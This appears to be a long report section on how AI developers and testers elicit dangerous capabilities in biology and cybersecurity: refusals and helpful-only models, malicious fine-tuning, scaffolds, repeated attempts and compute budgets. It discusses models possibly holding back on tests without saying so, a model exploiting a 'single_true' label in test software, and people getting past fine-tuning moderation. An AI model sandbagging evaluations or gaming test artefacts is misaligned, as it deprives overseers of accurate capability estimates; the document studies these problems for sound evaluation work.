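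The researchers also ran a small demonstration, which they summarised in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on knowledge, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%, and both complied with fewer than 15% of the requests. The demonstration does not show how dangerous any of these models was, because the questions are a weak proxy for weapons work. The researchers also say they chose their cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrarily.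 But the contrast between o1 and GPT-4o doesn't depend on the cut-offs, and a tester who had measured only knowledge would have missed it.

### OpenAI's tests in 2026

OpenAI now corrects for refusals in two ways. For its High threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices, it counts every refusal as a correct answer. For the Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts developing new threats, it also runs a helpful-only model. The table lists the Astra results that OpenAI reports with both an original and a corrected score.

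| Biology test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra | Corrected for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein (SHP2) | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35, helpful-only |
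| Coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45, helpful-only |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58, helpful-only |

The correction changed the outcome only on the test of tacit knowledge, which covers things that people mostly learn by working in a laboratory. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. It declined or only partly answered another 16, and counting those as correct puts it well above. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, also above the threshold. That figure assumes that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, which may be wrong if it refuses the hardest ones.

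Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it becomes less informative as models refuse more. A model that refused every question would score 100%, whatever it knew. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, with little change in ability. A helpful-only run avoids this problem because testers can mark the actual answers. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, so a more precise score would probably not have changed the safeguards there.

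At the Critical level, the helpful-only scores support OpenAI's conclusion that refusals were not hiding much, because on all three tests they are close to the original scores and far from the thresholds. On the protein test, the helpful-only model did slightly worse than the original, and OpenAI used the better result. Bowen and colleagues hold that a pre-mitigation model should do at least about as well as the released one on harmless subjects. The 0.05 gap could be chance, or the extra training could have reduced the model's ability. OpenAI gives no refusal rate for the helpful-only model in its account of these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how completely the training removed refusals. A fourth Critical test asks the model to predict whether variants of a virus used to deliver genes will assemble properly. OpenAI's discussion of it gives only one score, 0.528 against a threshold of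 0.600, and mentions no helpful-only run.

This is still more than OpenAI reported two months earlier. The discussion in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives a score corrected for refusals on only one of the four High biology tests, the one on tacit knowledge. GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-sized model in that family, reached 84.1% on that test. OpenAI did not describe helpful-only runs of its own on the three Critical tests it used at the time, although it gave SecureBio a version of the family's largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with safety measures removed.

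OpenAI says less about refusals in cybersecurity. For Astra, it describes the tools, the reasoning effort and the length of the runs, but not whether the model tested was helpful-only. The omission matters little for Astra, which reached the Critical threshold. It mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when OpenAI ruled out the Critical level partly because Sol could not produce a working attack of critical severity on well-defended software. However, Sol spent days in those runs looking for flaws and writing inputs that triggered them, so outright refusal probably doesn't explain its failure.

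Refusals can also change between versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes three kinds of variants built on one checkpoint. One had the biological filters around the model switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set that users get. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, an early variant without the filters rarely refused, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout. Testers who used only the variants without filters could have mistaken the missing refusals for a jump in ability, and the later refusals for a drop. SecureBio, which also ran other biology tests, found no distinct step change in biological ability.

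### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has kept using helpful-only models since it removed the requirement from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In July, it reported a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed, and the fully trained version refused. Testers could not have learned from the refusal alone whether the model was capable of running the campaign. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same kind of test on a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". That variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

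The September card's summary is less specific about biology, where Anthropic had a threshold to rule out. It treats Opus 5.5 as having the abilities it calls CB-1, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which relate to new ones. It bases the CB-2 judgment on weaknesses in the model's work that would limit how well it could stand in for scarce human experts. The summary does not specify which version of the model showed these weaknesses. Results from a helpful-only model would be stronger evidence, since safety training can make a model vague or overcautious in ways that look like incompetence.

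Anthropic has at least looked for this effect. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's account of a check on 1,000 transcripts, drawn at random from its dangerous-ability tests on two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model read them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Anthropic called the check lightweight, and it can find only what is visible in a transcript. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would regularly hold back without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi replied that nobody should count on this remaining true, and expected it to fail when the stakes were highest.

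Companies also now offer some customers versions of a model with fewer refusals. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Testing only Fable would therefore underestimate the capabilities of a product Anthropic already supplies.

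The 2025 finding about Google DeepMind concerns Gemini 1.5, which the company has long since replaced, so it does not show how the company tests its current models. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, does not mention a version without refusals, so a report with only post-mitigation scores would not break a promise made there.

### OpenAI's record on task fine-tuning

Of the three developers, only OpenAI promised task fine-tuning for every area of risk, in its December 2023 framework. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. These tests need specially made datasets and outside experts. In OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, The Decoder found that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task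 after fine-tuning, but found no such result for newer models.

The newspaper's account of hurried testing relied on people involved in the process, but outsiders can check the claim about fine-tuning against OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them transparently. It did not say that it had fine-tuned the newer models. The version of its own framework in force when it released o1 and o3-mini did contain such a requirement, which the company narrowed in the same month as the newspaper's report.

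Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already argued on his blog that companies should test the most capable versions of their models, including versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. He credited OpenAI for promising this when its competitors had not, but said the public deserved to know if it was not following through. He also warned that companies that skip these tests may be underestimating their models' worst risks. OpenAI may have run tests it did not publish, but it still asked readers to accept that o1 and o3-mini were below its thresholds without showing them the evidence it had promised to collect.

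### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Four months later, OpenAI carried out the kind of test Adler had asked for on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so OpenAI tried to find out in advance how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

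The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both areas, and with open-weight models from other developers. It did worse than o3. Compared with the other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach High, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

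The study is much better evidence than an ordinary low score, because the researchers made a serious attempt to measure g and had some of the best training tools in the industry. But they could not test methods that did not exist yet, and a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The comparison with o3 also depends on how well OpenAI had tested o3. If OpenAI had not given o3 similar training in biology and cybersecurity, o3 might have been closer to High than its scores suggested, and a score below o3's would be less reassuring.

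OpenAI describes nothing comparable in its account of the biology and cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.6 or Astra, both closed models. For both, it says it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It repeats its framework's warning that such results are only a lower bound and lists fine-tuning among the methods that could bring out more capability, but does not estimate how much more. Anthropic's old policy required only basic fine-tuning, not training on the dangerous tasks themselves.

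### The case against routine task fine-tuning

Cost is a real objection, but probably more for the data than for the computing. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips searching automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to its system card, so it can afford large safety experiments. Good training problems are harder to get. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used and made three questions from each. Testers who train a model on those 156 questions can no longer test it with them, so they need to commission new ones.

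A developer can limit the cost by fine-tuning only its strongest model. OpenAI tested only Sol for Critical cybersecurity ability and applied the result to its smaller siblings, Terra and Luna, because they had done worse on simpler tests. It could do the same with a fine-tuned Sol. It could also skip tasks where the model is far from the threshold. On a test of designing DNA sequences, Astra beat a freely available tool 11.27% of the time against a threshold of 90%, and fine-tuning is unlikely to close that gap. Fine-tuning is more likely to matter in the virus-assembly test, where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Earlier models scored about the same (0.528 for GPT-5.5 and 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol), although OpenAI changed the test slightly between Sol and Astra. Scores may have stalled because no model can predict much better from the test data, or because general training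 has stopped helping with this task. Fine-tuning a model on the task would help show which.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In one test that OpenAI has retired, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from groups of five. OpenAI had not told it that only one protein in each group would bind, but some interim versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". A model trained on this test could learn to use the label and score higher without getting any better at biology. Testers can avoid this by training on one set of tasks and testing on another that was designed separately, but this takes more work.

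Developers could also argue that further fine-tuning on particular tasks may add little after reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, already trains its reasoning models to try different strategies and notice their mistakes. This argument is plausible in programming and cybersecurity, where attackers need many of the same skills that paying customers want. It is less plausible in biology, because OpenAI has deliberately trained its models to refuse in many of the areas that its Critical threshold covers, so they probably get little useful practice there.

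Even in cybersecurity, general training can leave specific weaknesses. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a complete attack on well-defended software, OpenAI blamed the model's poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. Training on examples of successful attacks might have improved that judgement, but OpenAI does not report trying it. Two months later, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours of work and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra is a different and more capable model, so its success doesn't show that Sol could have done the same with fine-tuning, but it does show that a weakness OpenAI had partly relied on to rule out the Critical level did not last long.

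The best argument against task fine-tuning, and the one behind OpenAI's current framework, is that most attackers could not do it because they reach the model only through a monitored service. But the monitoring may not stop them. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the moderation on commercial fine-tuning services, and warn that thieves or insiders could take the weights. OpenAI has encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them, which makes theft less likely.

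An attacker's limits are irrelevant to OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, as they are to Anthropic's research thresholds, because each company's own staff have the weights. OpenAI placed Astra below High in this category. In one test, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI says this result is below its indicative threshold, but it doesn't report how Astra would do after training on the company's records of other bugs, something its researchers could try at any time.

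## Scaffolding, prompting and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning a model requires its weights or a training service that the developer controls, but anyone with an account can write a better prompt, surround the model with better software or ask it the same question ten times. So g has to cover prompting, scaffolding and repeated attempts even for a closed model behind a monitored service.

### How a scaffold works

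A language model only produces text, and a scaffold is the software that turns some of that text into actions. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a very simple one called ReAct, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. On a hacking exercise, such a loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and the format for requesting them.
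2. The model writes some reasoning and a request, such as a command that lists the files on a server.
3. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output, including any error messages, to the text so far.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request.
5. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold also has to shorten or summarise the earlier steps.

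Other scaffolds build on this loop. METR developed one called Triframe for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the main agent start more copies of the model to search code or plan. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

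At any step of the loop, a weak scaffold can make a model fail a task it could otherwise have done. METR's 2024 guidelines give many examples, such as instructions that describe a tool wrongly or a browsing tool that leaves out the part of a web page the task depends on. If the scaffold cuts too much from earlier steps, the model loses information it needs, and if it cuts too little, the model runs out of room in its context window. METR treats a wrong tool description as a spurious failure that testers must always fix, but it treats the amount to cut as a trade-off because no setting suits every task.

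Scaffolds can also bring out unhelpful habits. In METR's 2026 tests, GPT-5 running in Codex often finished with a report offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may be reluctant to uncheck items on a to-do list, which Claude Code encourages for long tasks.

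Some of these faults are hard to see in a score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, each under three scaffolds. One scaffold stops any command after 30 seconds. Models that tested their code after their last edit had roughly double the odds of solving a task, so a scaffold that cuts off slow tests may remove a useful step. The other two scaffolds have no such limit, but they gave the models a different version of the program Node from the one the grading software used. In only 13 of at least 3,852 trials, a model rebuilt a component with its version and the grader then crashed. A reader who saw only the scores would have taken all 13 for failures of the model.

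### Prompts and written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A model produces text in small pieces, with a limited amount of computation for each. Writing down each step of a five-step problem lets the model use earlier results in later steps, instead of having to do all five steps within the limit for a single piece.

Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to do this without a special prompt, and users can often choose how much effort the model puts in. The equivalent lapse today would be to run a test with reasoning turned off or set low. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that higher effort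 generally improves performance, though the gain varies by field, and asks testers to report the setting. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text academic papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

The wording of a prompt affects results in less predictable ways. Apollo Research cites a post in which Anthropic reported that trivial changes to a multiple-choice test, such as writing (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy by about five points. It also cites Sclar and colleagues (2023), who found differences of up to 76 points in some open models. These results are old, and newer models may be less sensitive. Some of METR's recommendations are simpler and should stay useful for longer, such as including the current date and an explanation of the tools in every prompt. For its 2026 tests, METR also changed Codex and Claude Code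 so that the model could see how much of its allowance remained.

Small losses can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine parts of a set-up retains 95% of a model's performance, the whole set-up retains 63%. At 90% each, it retains 39%. They acknowledge that treating the parts as independent is a simplification, since a strong scaffold can partly make up for a poor prompt.

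### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 0.67 in five attempts and 0.89 in ten.

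By the same formula, a run of failures can prove little. If p is 0.02 for a dangerous task, testers who try ten times will see no successes 82% of the time and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts rule out only values of p above about 0.26.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A benchmark score is an average over tasks of different difficulty, so putting it into the formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts. If a model always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average score is 0.2 and its best-of-10 score is also 0.2, not the 0.89 that the formula gives.

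OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results that can be compared with the formula. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A weaker comparison model solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If all its tasks had been equally hard and its attempts independent, the weaker model would have reached 96% within four attempts. Three more attempts solved only 29% of the tasks it had missed on the first, compared with 93% for Astra. Testers therefore can't reliably calculate a best-of-N score from a single-attempt score and have to run the attempts.

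Attempts at the same task can also fail for a shared reason. If the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, or the model misreads the instructions in the same way each time, ten attempts are little better than one. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, makes attempts more alike. On a live target, an early failure may alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed. Testers can address some of these problems by varying the prompt or scaffold between attempts.

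### Whether an attacker could recognise the success

Testers can tell which of ten attempts succeeded because they have an answer key, but an attacker may not be able to. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, an attacker who picks one of the ten answers at random is no more likely to get a correct one than with a single attempt. Trying two answers raises the chance to 0.36, and it reaches 0.89 only if the attacker can check or try all ten.

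In cybersecurity, an attacker can often check an attempt easily by seeing whether the break-in worked. A best-of-N score is then close to what an attacker could achieve, as long as failed attempts don't give the attack away. In biology, someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out which one is right, and novices are the least able to judge them by reading. A best-of-10 score there could greatly overstate how much the model helps.

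However, a model may be able to do some of the checking. UK AISI lists generating several responses and choosing the best as an elicitation technique, and Triframe uses copies of the model as raters. A fairer biology test could have the model produce ten answers and pick one without seeing the answer key, with testers scoring only that one. If p is 0.2, the result would usually fall between 0.2 and 0.89, and it would measure an ability that an attacker could use.

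Best-of-N can also reward guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone guessing at random has a 94% chance of getting the right answer at least once in ten tries. METR warns about lucky guesses and gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, for a best score of 9 and an average of 3.3. The spread may mean that a guess can earn a high score, but it could also come from an ambiguous task, software that sometimes crashes or poor elicitation. Testers need to read the transcripts before choosing between the best score and the average.

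NAAIMES therefore asks testers to report how they combined the attempts. With p at 0.2 and five attempts per task, the same model's success rate on the same task is 20% if testers average the attempts, 67% if they count the best of the five, and 6% if they require most of the attempts to succeed.

### How much scaffolds have added

The older estimates of these gains are out of date. UK AISI's figure of five to twenty times more training compute appears in a post on elicitation that its *Science of Evaluations* page dates to July 2025, and the post summarises research on even older models. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

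That result appears in one of the first controlled studies to include models from 2026. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every question three times with each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan and then carry it out. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting the data.

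Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference between scaffolds. On the harder questions, its best scaffold beat its worst by 14 points when Starace counted crashed runs as failures, and by 28 points (84% against 56%) after removing runs affected by a software fault. The fault had affected the two structured scaffolds most, but removing those runs may also have removed some of the harder questions. When Starace used only questions that every model had completed at least once with every scaffold, the gaps were close to those in the first count, so 14 points is the safer figure.

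Two features of the study limit what it can show about scaffolds alone. Starace turned reasoning off for every model to control costs, although a serious tester or attacker would normally leave it on. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, yet on the harder questions Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with one and 75.2% with the other. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved only 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to plan first, 23 points below its best scaffold. Testers therefore can't assume that a scaffold that suits one model will suit another.

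Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolds. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions once the faulty runs were excluded, but not on the harder ones, where Opus gained at least as much from scaffolding as the smaller models did. Threshold tests usually involve hard tasks, so developers have little reason to set g lower just because a model is more capable.

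Other comparisons have found larger gaps, partly because their weaker scaffolds were poorly suited to the tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) draws on results from HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for software problems, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5, at a medium setting, scored 46% with SWE-Agent and 12% with the general-purpose scaffold. The paper also reports that six leading models were only 4.9 points apart on another coding benchmark when they all used the same standard scaffold. Public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so these results don't show which component made the difference.

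*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test in which changing only the scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by as much as 27 points. A 27-point change is only four of the 15 tasks, and the researchers ran each task once, so chance could account for some of it.

| Model | Test | Set-ups compared | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
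| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | Low and high elicitation | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL leaderboard | General and specialised scaffold | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium setting | HAL leaderboard | General and specialised scaffold | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 15 customer-service tasks | Four scaffolds | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder questions | Three scaffolds | 14, or 28 without faulty runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA, harder questions | Three scaffolds | 17 |
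| GPT-5.5 | GAIA, harder questions | Three scaffolds | 6 |

Differences of this size could reverse a threshold decision. Suppose the threshold on a test is 40% and testers measure GPT-5 at 12%, its score with HAL's general scaffold. Even if they add 20 points to allow for further elicitation, they get 32% and conclude that the model is below the threshold, although it scores 46% with the specialised scaffold.

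METR's comparison suggests that the gap is much smaller between scaffolds that are already good. It measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with ReAct as with Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of samples when METR repeatedly resampled the results. GPT-5 did somewhat better with Triframe than with Codex, which came out ahead in 14.5% of samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR notes that it adapted the two commercial scaffolds only roughly, and that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests have no user to answer questions. It also saw no major improvement when it tried the commercial scaffolds on a few earlier models.

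These findings are compatible. A scaffold that lacks something the task requires can cut a model's score by half or more, while refining a competent one often adds little. The comparison AI Lab Watch recommends, against a strong public scaffold, is therefore especially useful to developers because it would reveal the large errors with modest effort.

Even two scaffolds with the same average score can succeed on different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, a very uncertain estimate, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The choice of scaffold probably affected success on particular tasks more than the choice of model did. The paper recommends testing each model with several scaffolds. Developers have a further reason to do this in threshold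 tests, because an attacker who needs to break into only one system can use whichever scaffold works on it.

### The UK institute's protocol

UK AISI wrote its elicitation protocol to make experiments comparable across its teams. Testers vary the prompts, the tools, the scaffold, the number of candidate answers and the number of copies of the model that criticise one another's work. They measure each change against a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance and run a small pilot first. They must not use tuning tasks in the final test. The checklist also includes fixing egregious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that could improve performance.

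Testers report their results in a common format and include changes that didn't help. UK AISI says this is to avoid duplicated work, but negative results are also evidence about g. If a team tried eight changes and none raised the score, a small allowance for further elicitation is more plausible than if it had tried only one.

Some of the institute's other practices make it harder to stop tuning at a convenient moment. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that its teams write an elicitation plan and a draft report before they get access to a model. They don't fix the final prompts in advance, because they can only choose them by working with the model. The institute conceded in the same post that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could elicit everything a well-motivated actor could.

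The NAAIMES guidance, which cites the UK protocol, is more specific about separating tuning from testing. It suggests using two to five items for manual exploration, then 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Under the guidance, testers should also record every setting they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final one. The document covers automated question-and-answer tests and leaves many problems of testing agents to other guides.

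Splitting a small test this way leaves few questions for the final score. OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, for example, would have only 12 to 18 left. With 18 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about 23 percentage points, too wide to be much use near a threshold. A tester could instead tune on one test and score the model on another.

Ignoring the split between practice and test tasks usually makes the score too high, which is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability. But METR points out that a set-up tuned too closely to the practice tasks can also lower the score on new ones, and suggests trying a less closely fitted version as a check. METR also says the total score should not fall when testers discard or repeat faulty runs, and treats a significantly lower score as evidence of gaming.

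The most direct way to find fixable failures is to read what the model did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. METR's guidelines would let a third party read the failed runs and check that the testers had fixed what they should have. The third party would need the transcripts, because a published score doesn't show why the model failed.

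### What system cards disclose

OpenAI's description of its elicitation of Astra gives little detail by the standard of the UK protocol. The company is fairly specific about its cybersecurity tests, but a reader can't tell from its general statement on scaffolding and prompting which methods the testers used on which test, how much each one added or which ones failed. Its SRE-Bench figures are more useful because the scores for one and four attempts show what repetition added.

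Anthropic sometimes reports results separately for different scaffolds, as the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* does for single-agent and multi-agent set-ups on BrowseComp, a test of web research. After finding 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic ran those problems again without the leaked answers, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. It also disclosed that it had re-verified only the best single-agent set-up. This is more detail than many safety tests get, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to want a high score on BrowseComp.

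The card also contains a scaffold result that weakened Anthropic's case. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with an experimental scaffold, above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed its research threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions. Readers can see from the result that the tests no longer ruled out the model having crossed the threshold, but they have to trust the company about the survey.

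Readers also depend on developers to describe their tests accurately. Six days after Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".

Independent studies are easier to judge. Starace published the code and configuration files, and METR named the models, the scaffolds and its changes to them, so other researchers can repeat much of the work or identify weak points. A system card would need similar detail to support a finding that a model is below a threshold. For example, Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on OpenAI's test of 41 bugs from its own research. A scaffold effect of 6 points, as Starace found for GPT-5.5, would mean two or three more bugs, and one of 17 points, as for Gemini, would mean seven. To know whether either effect would change the finding, a reader needs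 the threshold, the number of attempts per bug and the scores with any other scaffolds OpenAI tried.

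## Compute and time spent on testing

Fine-tuning, longer runs and repeated attempts use computing power, and finding out why a model keeps failing takes days or weeks of access to it. A developer with an excellent scaffold can still record a low score if it cuts each run off early or releases the model before anyone has read the failed runs. Compute and time therefore affect g, the allowance for further elicitation.

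### What 1% of a training run would buy

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model as having an ability if someone could elicit it for less than 1% of the model's training cost. That threshold would be $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion.

Running the tests alone would use little of either sum. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work from early 2026 with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10 and the maximum below $60. Five runs at each of the 71 tasks in the institute's capture-the-flag suite would cost about $3,550 at the average price and less than $21,300 at the maximum. A budget of $1 million would pay for these five runs per task more than 280 times at the average price.

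Longer tasks cost much more to run. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens cost $1,200. Five runs at each of 100 week-long tasks would cost $600,000 if each run used a billion tokens. That is 60% of the 1% for a $100 million model and 6% of the 1% for a $1 billion model.

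OpenAI spent 700,000 chip-hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour. That is about 1% of the cost of a $100 million model, but it went to testing safeguards rather than eliciting dangerous abilities.

### What developers disclose about their budgets

It is unclear whether any developer publishes its total spending on elicitation, either in money or as a share of training cost. The figures in system cards mostly concern single tests. OpenAI reports Astra's scores for one and for four attempts on SRE-Bench, and the 29 hours the model needed to break into a browser. Anthropic's corrected card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists an unlimited token budget for one test. These figures help readers judge each test, but readers cannot add them up to measure a developer's overall effort.

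UK AISI gives more detail. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and reports the number of runs and the token limit for each group of tests. On the harder capture-the-flag exercises, the institute gave every model an average of five runs, each of up to 50 million tokens. It also ran Mythos Preview ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished the attack in three of the ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its progress was still rising at the token limit, and the institute expected it to keep rising with more tokens. Readers can therefore tell that the 22-step average is a lower bound, and how much compute the model used to reach it.

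The institute wrote in March 2026 that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice was not yet consistent. If a report omits these limits, readers cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it reached a limit.

### How scores rise with the token budget

Agents use many tokens because the model processes the earlier text again at every step. If that text is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 2.5 million tokens covers about 25 steps, and a budget of 50 million covers about 500. An attack that needs 60 steps will fail under the smaller budget, however capable the model is.

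In the work with Irregular, AISI ran models released through November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Both condensed the earlier steps of long runs. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. It also gave a hypothetical example of a model that might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million.

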